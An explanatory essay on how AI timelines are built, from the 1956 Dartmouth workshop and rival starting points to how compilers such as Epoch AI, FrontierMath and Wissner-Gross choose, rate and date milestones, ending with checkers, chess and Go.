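# The AI timeline from the Dartmouth workshop to near-term predictions, and how its milestones are chosen and judged

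## What an AI timeline is and why it usually starts in 1956

An AI timeline is a dated list of events that its compiler thinks mark progress in artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make machines do things that require intelligence when people do them. Most timelines begin with a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in 1956, then list programs that played games, proved theorems or recognised images. Many also include predicted events.

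A timeline also gives readers an impression of speed, whether or not its compiler intended one. Wikipedia's timeline of AI has about as many entries for the 1950s as for the whole period from Greek myth to 1580. This partly reflects real acceleration, but it's probably also because people know more about 1950s computing than about medieval automata, and so list smaller events from the 1950s. The same choices about what to list affect any prediction made by extending the timeline into the future.

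A milestone is an event or level of performance that someone singles out as significant progress, such as the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that found proofs in formal logic. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare AI systems. For example, the first 52 theorems in chapter two of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, could serve as a small benchmark, on which the Logic Theorist would score 38. An inclusion rule is a stated condition that an event must meet to be included in a timeline. The rule "only programs that ran on a computer", for example, would include the Logic Theorist and exclude every paper that proposed a thinking machine without building one.

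Resolution criteria are the written conditions for deciding whether a timeline's predictions came true, including the date, the evidence and the judge. In 2006 John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop, thought human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. Nobody can judge that prediction without a criterion such as "by 31 December 2056 one machine has passed these ten university examinations, and these five examiners confirm it".

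### The proposal and the money

The workshop began as a grant application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which asked for a two-month study by ten men. McCarthy was then an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, and Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard who had built a machine for simulating learning by nerve nets. The other two signatories were Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory. The four conjectured that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They listed seven topics: programming automatic computers, using language, neuron nets, measuring the size of a calculation, self-improvement, forming abstractions,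 and the place of randomness in creativity. They hoped to make a significant advance on at least one of them in one summer.

McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" out of irritation. He and Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume that Shannon wanted to give a modest title, *Automata Studies*, and too few of the papers had anything to do with intelligent machines. McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that for the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". He vaguely remembered coming across the phrase somewhere before, but nobody has found an earlier use.

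Accounts of the funding differ. The Rockefeller Archive Center, which holds the Rockefeller Foundation's correspondence, reports that McCarthy requested $13,500 for two months and that the foundation offered $7,500 for five weeks. McCarthy remembered asking for $15,000, and Hertog (2026), writing in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, gives $14,000. The archive's figure is preferable because the others rest on memory or rounding. Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, told McCarthy that colleagues found the new field "difficult to grasp very clearly" and that this suggested "a modest gamble". Morison sent his letter on 30 November 1955, when most of the people McCarthy wanted already had summer plans. McCarthy later thought he should have aimed for 1957, and doubted that the group had spent all of the $7,500.

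### Eight weeks, a few people at a time

Much of what historians know about the summer comes from notes taken by Ray Solomonoff, a young researcher interested in how machines might learn by induction, and Trenchard More, whom Rochester sent in his own place for three weeks. *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*, by Ray's wife, Grace Solomonoff, reconstructs the workshop from these notes and from interviews. She warns that her account is a "Ray's eye view", but the notes are better evidence of attendance and dates than anyone's later recollection.

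In May 1956 McCarthy told the foundation to expect eleven people, six of them for the full period. Two of the eleven never came, and only McCarthy, Minsky and Ray Solomonoff stayed throughout. McCarthy lost his attendance list, but Ray Solomonoff's has twenty entries, one of them just "Shoulder's friend", and a few other people seem to have dropped in as well. Between three and about eight people attended on a given day, and in the week of 16 July only McCarthy, More, Ray Solomonoff and Tom Etter were there. The Dartmouth (2023), the college's student newspaper, gives the length as six weeks, as many accounts do, while Ray Solomonoff's notes put it at roughly eight, from about 18 June to 17 August.

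Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, of what is now Carnegie Mellon University, stayed only a few days but presented the most advanced work at the workshop, a program called the Logic Theorist that they had written with Cliff Shaw. It treated a proof as a search through a tree in which each branch was a sequence of permitted operations on logical formulas. Such a tree quickly grows too large to explore, so the program used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to drop unpromising branches. According to McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Workshop*, written fifty years later, Newell and Simon also compared the program's output with records of students working the same problems. The students had only rules for manipulating strings of symbols and were not supposed to understand the logic behind them.

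None of this came out of the workshop. *Conjoined Twins*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of computing, recounts that about six months before it, Simon told his students that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. He meant that they had simulated the program on paper. The only other participant with results from a running program was Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers player that learned. McCarthy wrote in *The Dartmouth Conference* that he and Minsky "had theories."

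McCarthy tried to find the group a common project. On 7 August he asked the others about working on chess, and Ray Solomonoff wrote down their answers. Shannon was interested but doubted its relevance, Rochester would go along if nothing better came up, and Minsky was "very much against". The idea came to nothing, and the participants wrote no joint report and settled on no general theory of learning. By McCarthy's account, those who already worked on AI mostly carried on as before, and those who worked on something else did not take it up. Solomonoff privately concluded that he had met some interesting people and found out "how poor most thought in this field is".

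Some ideas did lead to later work, though. Minsky sketched a program that would prove theorems in plane geometry by first checking against a diagram whether a statement looked true. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working version by 1959. McCarthy liked how Newell and Simon stored formulas as lists but disliked their programming language, and by 1958 this had led him to design Lisp, which AI researchers used for decades.

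### Why this summer became the beginning

McCarthy gave two reasons for thinking the workshop mattered, though its record makes it look like an odd choice for the founding of a field. It named the subject, and it made the subject respectable enough for researchers to ask for support. When he and Minsky told an MIT administrator in 1958 that they wanted an artificial intelligence laboratory, the administrator responded with enthusiasm "rather than with a blank stare". Newell and Simon kept using their own label, "complex information processing", for some years but eventually gave it up.

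The later careers of the people who attended probably did more than the name to make 1956 the usual starting point. The Association for Computing Machinery began giving the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in 1966, and four of the eleven people who received it in the first decade were McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon. As Communications of the ACM points out, these four also founded the three leading American centres of AI research, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. They trained the next generation of researchers and told the story of the field. Newell, for instance, described its history as a series of forks at which his own side had taken the AI branch. All four had attended the Dartmouth workshop, so it was the natural starting point for that story.

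Institutions with a stake in the 1956 date have kept it in use. Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* presents the workshop as the start of AI, and the college has put up a plaque, held a fiftieth-anniversary conference and planned a seventieth for the autumn of 2026. This does not make the date wrong, but it does make the date's popularity weak evidence of the workshop's importance. Newell and Simon had their program before they arrived and would very likely have led the field without attending.

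The phrase "artificial intelligence" appears in the August 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, so even a timeline that starts with the name should begin in 1955 rather than 1956. Communications of the ACM gives 1955 as the strict answer.

### The rival starting points

Other inclusion rules pick out other beginnings.

| Start | Event | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|
| Antiquity | Myths of Talos and other artificial beings | Anyone imagined a made mind |
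| 1943 | McCulloch and Pitts's model of the neuron | Someone described a neural network mathematically |
| 1946 | First Macy conference on feedback systems | Researchers met regularly to compare brains and machines |
| 1950 | Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" | Someone proposed programming a computer to think |
| 1951 | Checkers and chess programs at Manchester | A program for an intellectual game ran on a computer |
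| 1955–56 | Dartmouth proposal and workshop | The field had its name |

Wikipedia's timeline starts the earliest. It opens with Hephaestus, Pygmalion and the bronze giant Talos, and lists more than fifty entries before 1950. One of them is the Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton of 1769 that had a person hidden inside. McCarthy rejected such starting points, saying that religion and science fiction offered no serious ideas about how to build anything. This works well as an inclusion rule because it removes the myths and the Turk but keeps Leibniz, who wanted a logic that could settle human questions by calculation.

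The case for 1943 is much stronger. That year Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, treated the neuron as a switch that is either on or off, and argued that networks of such switches are equivalent to statements in formal logic. Two years later John von Neumann borrowed their vocabulary to describe the basic design of the modern computer, calling its logic elements neurons. The Dartmouth proposal's section on neuron nets names Pitts and McCulloch among those who had already done "considerable" work, and McCulloch visited the workshop briefly.

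An AI timeline could also start with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The subject took shape at the Macy conferences, the first of which the American Society for Cybernetics dates to 8 and 9 March 1946. McCulloch chaired the meetings, and the core group included Pitts, von Neumann and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had not yet named the subject. Ten years later McCarthy deliberately avoided that name. He thought cybernetics was too attached to analog feedback, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, used unpublished archives to trace the relations between the three subjects in the 1950s and described them as complex. Starting a timeline at Dartmouth means accepting the separation between AI and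 cybernetics that McCarthy wanted.

In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "can a machine think?" with a test of whether a computer could pass for a human in written conversation. McCarthy, who organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, considered how far it was the beginning of AI. He credited Turing with the first proposal to use stored-program computers for AI, and Newell and Simon with the first continuous work, which he dated to 1954. He treated 1956 mainly as the year AI was publicly declared a field.

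### What the choice of start does to the story

Timelines that open in 1956 tend to start with the Logic Theorist and understate the early role of neural networks. This makes symbolic AI, the programming of explicit rules for manipulating symbols, look like the original form of the field, and neural networks like a sideline that faded and unexpectedly returned much later. Neuron nets were on the workshop's agenda, and both Minsky and Rochester had worked on them. The proceedings of an engineering symposium that September included only two papers on the participants' work, one on the Logic Theorist and one in which Rochester and co-workers simulated networks of brain cells. A citation analysis reported in Communications of the ACM found that neural-network research was the more prominent approach through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, and fell well behind symbolic work only in the 1970s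 and 1980s. The association of 1956 with symbolic AI owes much to what the four prizewinners did afterwards.

If the timeline starts in 1943 instead, neural networks become the main line of development. It runs from McCulloch and Pitts through Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a simple trainable network of the late 1950s, to the large networks behind today's chatbots, and the symbolic decades become a detour. Present-day AI then looks like a return to the founders, rather than the break with them that a 1956 start suggests. This version flatters the present, and it has its own flaw, because McCulloch and Pitts wrote about neurons to show that they could carry out formal logic. The symbolic camp can therefore claim their 1943 paper as an ancestor too.

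Starting in 1956 also places the origin of AI in the United States. All four Dartmouth proposers worked there, as did nearly everyone who came, and the laboratories that followed were American. A timeline that began with the first running program would open in Manchester, where Christopher Strachey's checkers program and Dietrich Prinz's chess program date from 1951. British researchers held their own founding meeting in 1958, a symposium at Teddington on the "mechanisation of thought processes". In the Soviet Union the subject developed under the older name of cybernetics, which gained ground there after Stalin's death in 1953, as Manion notes in *Machine Intelligence is not Artificial*. Anyone who compiles a timeline only from work labelled artificial intelligence will miss much of what happened in both countries.

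## Choosing which events count as milestones

A compiler who stops using the label "artificial intelligence" to pick events needs another rule. In practice, an editor chooses the events, an organisation publishes thresholds, a panel of experts rates the candidates, or someone counts how often the literature mentions each one. Compilers who use different rules can produce histories with almost no events in common, even if they agree on every date.

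### Editors' choices

Most popular timelines depend on an editor's sense of what matters. The World Economic Forum's *A short history of AI in 10 landmark moments*, written in 2024, is typical. It opens with Theseus, a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950 and that found its way through a maze by trial and error. The Dartmouth workshop comes next, followed by two early neural networks, the perceptron and ADALINE. Between 1960 and 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the list includes only two "AI winters", periods when funding and research fell away. Each winter has to count as a moment for the list to reach ten. The remaining entries are AlexNet, a neural network that made a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and the language models of one company, OpenAI.

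The article gives no reasons for these choices, but every system it describes from before 1997 learned from experience, including TD-Gammon, a backgammon program mentioned in its discussion of the AI winters. The list therefore includes the Dartmouth workshop but not the Logic Theorist.

Wikipedia's volunteer-edited timeline, by contrast, has entries for the Logic Theorist and for ELIZA, a mid-1960s conversation program that imitated a psychotherapist, but none for the perceptron. It mentions the perceptron, Rosenblatt's network, only in entries for 1963 and 1969 about its limitations. The timeline has no stated inclusion rule, so readers can't tell whether the editors left the perceptron out deliberately or by oversight.

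Longer lists have the same problem. Globaïa's *Artificial Intelligence Timeline* lists 529 events, labelled by significance. Talos is "notable" while the copper knights of the Lancelot romances are "minor", and the abacus ranks above tic-tac-toe. The compilers drew on Wikipedia and other existing collections, so the list can repeat their omissions. Such copying also makes an event's appearance in many timelines weaker evidence of its importance.

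### Written thresholds

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes its criteria. Its database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026. To get in at all, a model needs reliable documentation and a component that learns, and someone must actually have trained it. Epoch's staff then mark a model as notable if it meets any one of these conditions:

- over 5,000 citations;
- a training cost of over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
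- over one million monthly active users;
- the best performance of its time on a task of genuine interest, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- an equivalent level of historical significance;
- notability at least as great as the above, at the staff's discretion.

A benchmark counts as recognised if it has 100 citations, ten submissions from at least three research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. A model can also qualify by its cost, and the threshold rises with the cost of the most expensive model so far. If that model had cost $500 million, a new one would need to cost at least $5 million.

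These conditions are much easier to check than an editor's taste, but they have changed. An earlier Epoch AI description of the database lists only citations, improvement on the state of the art and historical significance. Epoch AI's data page still sets the citation threshold at 1,000, while the documentation sets it at 5,000. The published change log, whose last entry is from July 2025, does not explain the difference, so anyone trying to reproduce the set of notable models would have to ask which number applies.

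The last two conditions also reintroduce the editor's judgment, for good reason. Many early neural networks performed worse than rival methods but still shaped later work, so a rule based only on performance would miss them.

The requirement for a trained model excludes purely theoretical work. In its worked examples, Epoch AI accepts the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, the learning machine that Marvin Minsky built before Dartmouth, even though no separate paper describes it. Minsky's theoretical study of such systems does not qualify because he trained no model in it. McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 model of the neuron would fail for the same reason, so a timeline built on these rules could not start with it.

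### Eight events under four rules

The table below applies four rules to eight famous events. The first two rules were described above. The third is inclusion in a list of the "most publicized" advances of the previous thirty years, which Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist and computer scientist, compiled in 2016 for Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*. The fourth, added for contrast, is that the system beat a leading human player in a public match. The Epoch column shows which events meet the published conditions, not which ones are in the database.

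| Event | World Economic Forum | Epoch AI's conditions | Edge list | Beat a leading player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist, 1956 | No | No: nothing learned | Too early | No |
| Perceptron, 1958 | Yes | Yes: historical significance | Too early | No |
| ELIZA, mid-1960s | No | No: hand-written script | Too early | No |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Yes | Yes: citations, best result | No | No |
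| AlphaGo, 2016 | No | Yes: citations, best result | Too late | Yes |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Yes | Yes: citations, cost | Too late | No |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Yes | Yes: users | Too late | No |

The learning requirement clearly excludes the Logic Theorist, whose programmers chose its rules of thumb themselves. Deep Blue is harder to classify. It won mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions on special chips, and its engineers set most of the function for scoring them by hand. By that description, it was a "non-learned algorithm", which the rules exclude. But it also used the Extended Book, a collection of 700,000 grandmaster games that Wissner-Gross treats as its key dataset. Deep Blue could qualify if extracting statistics from old games counts as learning, though the natural reading is that it doesn't qualify, since the games guided only part of its play.

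Deep Blue is thus the only one of the eight that clearly meets three of the rules, and it probably fails the fourth. The World Economic Forum's list includes two AI winters but omits AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlexNet was eligible for Wissner-Gross's list, but he chose GoogLeNet, a later image-recognition network.

Epoch's database records trained models, and ChatGPT is a product, so the database would list the model underneath it. Where several models are closely related, the staff prefer the version that used the most computing power. These rules suit a study of how developers train models better than a history of AI in society, because the release of a free chatbot mattered far more to the public than the training run behind it.

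### Panels of experts

Citations, costs and user numbers are of little help in judging the significance of an unsolved mathematics problem, so Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project on open problems relies on mathematicians' ratings. The project started in early 2026 with a pilot set of 14 problems, and the contributing mathematicians rated their significance themselves. For the full release in July, an editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviewed the submissions.

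Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers of math problems. A "moderately interesting" problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A "solid result" is one that a strong researcher would be happy to have as typical work. The median person in an area as broad as number theory would take note of a "major advance", and the median mathematician in any area would want to know about a "breakthrough". Problems that seemed to fit two tiers went into the lower one, because downgrading a problem after somebody had solved it would be disappointing.

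If people rate problems in advance, their ratings can't depend on who solves them. The ratings also allow fairly precise statements, such as that AI has solved several problems rated moderately interesting but none rated a major advance.

These judgments are still opinions. In board comments published by Epoch AI, Bloom expects every mathematician to find some problem on the list baffling, and Litt admits not caring for some of them. Bloom alone picked the problems for a companion benchmark, choosing 68 of the 652 open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls this approach "highly subjective" but argues that even a coarse sorting is better than treating all Erdős problems as equal.

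The scoring imposes a bigger limitation, because a computer program, the verifier, must be able to check every solution to the main set of open problems. This favours problems that ask for a particular object or algorithm, and tilts the set towards combinatorics and number theory. Romik pointed out that a disproof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, would suit the format, but a proof would not. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The benchmark therefore could not have included the most famous mathematical result of the year.

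After a panel agrees that a problem is important, it still has to decide whether AI solved it. In August 2026 Epoch AI credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23, an exceptional structure in the theory of symmetry, because one of the solvers said that the boundary between human and AI reasoning was unclear. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems where AI was instrumental but not autonomous. It suggested that analysts who need to classify every solution as either human or AI count these as AI, which raises the number of AI milestones even if no more problems have been solved.

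### Counting mentions, and asking models

djbinder replaced the panel with a count, ranking open mathematics problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, in which the best single year saw four. At an annual rate, the pace was sixteen times the old record and more than sixty times the old average.

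djbinder also found no support in the count for the common suspicion that AI mostly finds counterexamples (single objects that refute a general claim). Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. A benchmark with verifiers could not have tested this suspicion, because its format favours counterexamples.

Mentions measure how much mathematicians talk about a problem, which is related to importance but distinct from it. They are easier to count when a problem has a distinctive name than when authors restate it in their own words. Large fields also produce more papers than small ones, and old problems have had longer to collect mentions. Historical comparisons need particular care because a problem solved in 1995 stopped gathering mentions as an open problem that year, so a ranking that ignored this would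 understate what people achieved earlier. Correcting for such a bias could shrink the contrast, but the bias would have to be enormous to account for a sixtyfold difference.

A newer method uses AI models to produce the ranking. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) had language models compare problems in pairs, then combined their judgements into one list. The criteria included how central a problem is to its field, how far its influence reaches and how famous it is. Judgements from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have a weight of 1.00, compared with 0.95 for GLM and 0.90 for DeepSeek, two Chinese model families. ProofAtlas describes these weights as modelling choices and says the result is not an expert consensus.

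Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, used this ranking to assess the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI published on 6 October 2026. The 372 included 90 of the 500 top-ranked problems. OpenAI's own models had helped to rank the problems, which is a little awkward, but they were judging the questions and not the answers. The models also learned what is important from the same literature that a mention count draws on, so agreement between the two methods would not be independent confirmation.

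### What gets in and what stays out

Modern systems dominate every list, partly because of how the entries are collected. Epoch AI's database has 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from 2010 onward. People do train far more models now, but the staff also search for them differently. They took the older models mostly from textbooks and reviews, whereas they look for new ones through weekly automated searches, news coverage and the announcements of leading laboratories. An obscure model from 2024 is therefore much more likely to be included than an equally obscure one from 1994.

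Early work also gets into textbooks when the methods that grew out of it eventually succeed. The perceptron is a landmark today because its descendants, modern neural networks, came to dominate the field. In the mid-1980s, when companies were investing in rule-based "expert systems", an editor might well have given its place to MYCIN, a 1970s program that used rules to diagnose infections. This survivorship bias is hard to correct because fewer people remained to write about the abandoned lines of research.

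Citations favour older models, because new ones have hardly any. A new model must instead qualify as notable through its training cost, its number of users or a benchmark result, and the first two favour companies. Few university groups can spend a million dollars on one training run or attract a million users. Companies also control their own publicity. Epoch AI tries to add the most prominent releases within days, while less prominent ones can wait for months, so the newest entries tend to favour whoever made the biggest announcements.

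Publicity does not last, however. Of the six highly publicised advances on Wissner-Gross's 2016 list, only Deep Blue also appears on the World Economic Forum's 2024 list. The five missing advances include IBM Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which was a sensation in 2011.

Timelines rarely include failures, so they cannot show how often attempts succeed. Epoch AI says that its open problems can supply the missing "denominator", the number of attempts. Leech and colleagues report that the model behind OpenAI's October release had tried about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results amount to roughly 9%. It fully solved 63% of those 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. A timeline would rightly record a historic day for mathematics, but the 6% is a better guide to how the model would do on another hard problem.

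The Erdős benchmark counts failures by design. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. In Epoch AI's first published results, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000, most of which went on problems it did not solve. The five solutions cost between $47 and $1,384 each, so someone who saw only those would conclude that breakthroughs had become cheap.

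Records of failure are also easy to lose. Epoch AI stopped showing failed AI attempts on its open-problem pages in June 2026, though it still reports solutions and notable partial progress. OpenAI supplied the prompts for only ten of its October proofs, according to Leech and colleagues, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the model had with the rest.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler expressed this by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Someone who thinks this way when compiling an AI timeline leaves out past successes or redescribes them as mere computation.

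Chess is the standard example. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon thought that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. After Deep Blue won, many people concluded that chess had needed only fast calculation. People who complain of the AI effect object that if passing a test disqualifies the test, no series of successes could ever count as progress towards intelligence.

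The reply, which seems right in this case, is that chess was a poor test of intelligence. It looked like a good one because people who play well use planning, memory and judgement that they also use elsewhere. Nobody could be sure whether a machine would need the same abilities until Deep Blue won without them. It could not play checkers or write a letter. It was reasonable to think less of chess as a measure of intelligence after learning how the machine worked. The win still counts as a milestone, but only in game-playing and search.

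A recent case is less clear. The mathematician Will Brian contributed a problem to the FrontierMath pilot and rated it moderately interesting. The problem is about hypergraphs, which are networks where one link can join more than two points. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price then got a solution from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, and Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* quotes Brian calling it "an exciting solution to a problem I find very interesting". On 31 July 2026 Epoch removed the problem from the benchmark, saying it was not notable enough regardless of what the AI's solution contained.

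Brian's problem fell below Epoch AI's standard because Epoch tightened that standard between the pilot and the full release. The lowest tier in the July rules requires a problem to be at least ten years old, and this one came from a paper Brian wrote with Paul Larson in 2019, as Epoch noted when announcing the solution. It would have been about three years too young whoever had solved it, so there is an innocent explanation for what looks like the AI effect.

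The change log still leaves some room for suspicion. In March 2026, Epoch AI removed one other problem for lack of significance, saying that a solution would not be publishable in its own right, and that problem also had an AI-generated solution. It dropped unsolved problems only for technical reasons, such as unreliable verifiers. Two cases are too few to establish a bias, and easy problems are more likely both to be solved by AI and to turn out minor. A solution also draws attention to a problem that nobody had examined closely before. To separate these explanations, mathematicians would need to rate solved and unsolved problems together without knowing which were which.

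People will still be tempted to judge milestones in hindsight. Bloom, in commentary published by Epoch AI, expects to revise his view of a problem's difficulty if the solution turns out simpler than expected, "if not officially, then at least in my view". To limit this, Epoch AI wrote down in advance what would make it discount a success. Objections recorded beforehand deserve more weight than the same objections made afterwards. Its list includes cases where an existing result already supplied most of the solution, or where a company solved the problem by running a conventional search on a supercomputer for a month, an objection similar to the one made about Deep Blue.

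It has also become harder to reply that the old test was a poor one. That reply worked for Deep Blue because the machine could only play chess. GPT-5.4 Pro is a general-purpose model that nobody built to construct hypergraphs, and people also use models like it for programming and writing. Someone who dismisses one of its successes as narrow has to explain why the same system succeeds at so many other things.

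### When the list decides the answer

Wissner-Gross compiled his list to find out what had held AI back. In his Edge essay, he compared two intervals for each advance, the time since someone first published the main algorithm and the time since the main dataset became available.

| Advance | Year | Years since algorithm | Years since dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level speech recognition | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
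| Deep Blue beats Kasparov | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies images | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DeepMind's program plays Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

The algorithms had existed for about eighteen years before the breakthroughs, and the datasets for less than three. Wissner-Gross suggested that data, not algorithms, might have been the limiting factor, and that the field should put more effort into building datasets.

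Part of the gap arises because he dated algorithms from their first ancestor and datasets from their latest version. He counted 25 years for GoogLeNet because convolutional networks go back to 1989, although GoogLeNet itself was a new design. He counted one year for Watson's text because its makers had updated it the year before, although Wikipedia, one of its main sources, had existed since 2001. Dating the algorithm from GoogLeNet's own design would reduce the 25 years to zero, and dating Watson's data from the founding of Wikipedia would increase the one year to ten.

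The choice of events matters just as much. The World Economic Forum's list ends with GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and ChatGPT (2022). Their main algorithm is the Transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The three systems followed it by two, three and five years, an average of a little over three years, which is close to Wissner-Gross's figure for datasets. An essayist who used only those three events could argue that the lack of the right architecture had held AI back.

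Wissner-Gross's list also includes no large, good dataset that led to nothing. Without such cases, the short interval could just mean that researchers prefer to use fresh data when they have it. Six hand-picked successes aren't enough to establish the hypothesis, but it may still be right, and vast collections of text did prove very important for language models.

Measured trends have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The World Economic Forum reports that AI's computational power used to double about every 20 months, or grow about 1.5 times a year, and by 2024 was doubling every six months, or growing four times a year. These figures match the findings of *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, the report for which Epoch AI first created its database. The figures describe the computation that developers use to train notable models, so the growth rates depend partly on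 which models count as notable.

Suppose ten models come out each year. Nine always use one unit of computation, while the largest uses 10 units in the first year, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. Someone who selects models by cost will find rapid growth in computation, but someone who selects by citations may find much less, since a small model can be very influential.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) offers several such selections. "Frontier" models were among the ten largest by training computation when they came out, so by definition their trend follows the top of the range. "Large-scale" models used at least 10^23 arithmetic operations. This fixed cutoff excludes every small model, which makes early years look emptier than they were. "Notable" models were selected by a mix of cost, fame, performance and influence, and the staff collected the older ones differently from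 the newer ones. That difference could explain some of the apparent change of pace around 2010.

The selection of models is unlikely to account for most of the measured growth in training compute. Fourfold growth each year compounds to about a millionfold in ten years, and no plausible set of omitted models would explain an increase that large. Errors in the individual estimates are also unlikely to explain it, since Epoch AI considers even the least certain ones accurate to within a factor of 30. The exact doubling time is much more sensitive to the selection, because adding or removing a few dozen small recent models can change the slope of the fitted line.

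## Deciding when a milestone was reached

Once compilers have chosen an event for a timeline, they still have to date it, and famous events usually have several possible dates. Compilers variously say that computers overtook people at checkers in 1962, 1994 or 2007. They agree on what happened in those years but differ over which stage of the work counts, which people the machine has to match, under what conditions, and how often it has to succeed.

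A typical milestone has four possible dates: when the system first achieves the result, when its makers publish an account of it, when they release the system for others to use, and when outsiders confirm that it works. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, in private in October 2015. The public found out on 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published the paper. Google DeepMind never released the program, so a timeline that dates milestones by release would omit it.

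The date of the first demonstration is closest to what most timelines are supposed to record, when machines became able to do something, but the developer controls when anyone hears about it. Someone who bet in November 2015 that no program would beat a professional Go player that year could not have known that one already had. Publication dates are easier to check and fairer to forecasters. Release dates suit a history of how people used AI. Confirmation dates are the safest choice but can lag by years. It is probably best to use the demonstration date where a good record exists and to print the publication date next to it.

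The choice of human baseline, the human score that an AI result is compared with, can shift a date by even more. "Human level" at a board game might mean the level of a keen amateur, a professional or the world champion, and machines can reach these levels decades apart. The date can also depend on how long each side had to think, what hardware the machine ran on, and whether people adjusted it during the match. A machine that wins only once may just have been lucky.

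### Checkers, chess and Go

| Game | Date | Event | Standard it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 1962 | Samuel's program beats Robert Nealey | One game against a strong amateur |
| Checkers | 1994 | Chinook takes the world title | Champion, who withdrew |
| Checkers | 2007 | Chinook's makers solve the game | Proof, with no opponent |
| Chess | 1988 | Deep Thought beats Bent Larsen | One tournament game against a grandmaster |
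| Chess | 1997 | Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov | Match against the champion |
| Chess | 2006 | Deep Fritz beats Vladimir Kramnik | The same, on an ordinary computer |
| Go | October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui | Match against a professional, in private |
| Go | March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Public match against one of the best players |
| Go | May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie | Match against the top-ranked player |

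The 1962 date for checkers is the weakest in the table. Arthur Samuel's program won a single game against Nealey. The publicity exaggerated Nealey's strength, and he won the rematch. In 1966 the program lost all eight games it played against two of the world's best players.

Chinook, which Jonathan Schaeffer's team built at the University of Alberta, was a much more serious contender. In 1992 it lost a title match to Marion Tinsley, the world champion, by four wins to two with 33 draws. Even two wins were remarkable, because Tinsley had lost only a handful of games in the previous forty years. They met again in 1994 and drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness, which gave Chinook the title even though it had never won a match against him. Tinsley died the next year. In 2007 Schaeffer's team proved that neither side can force a win from the starting position. The proof doesn't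 depend on a comparison with human players, and it also establishes reliability, because a program that follows it cannot lose.

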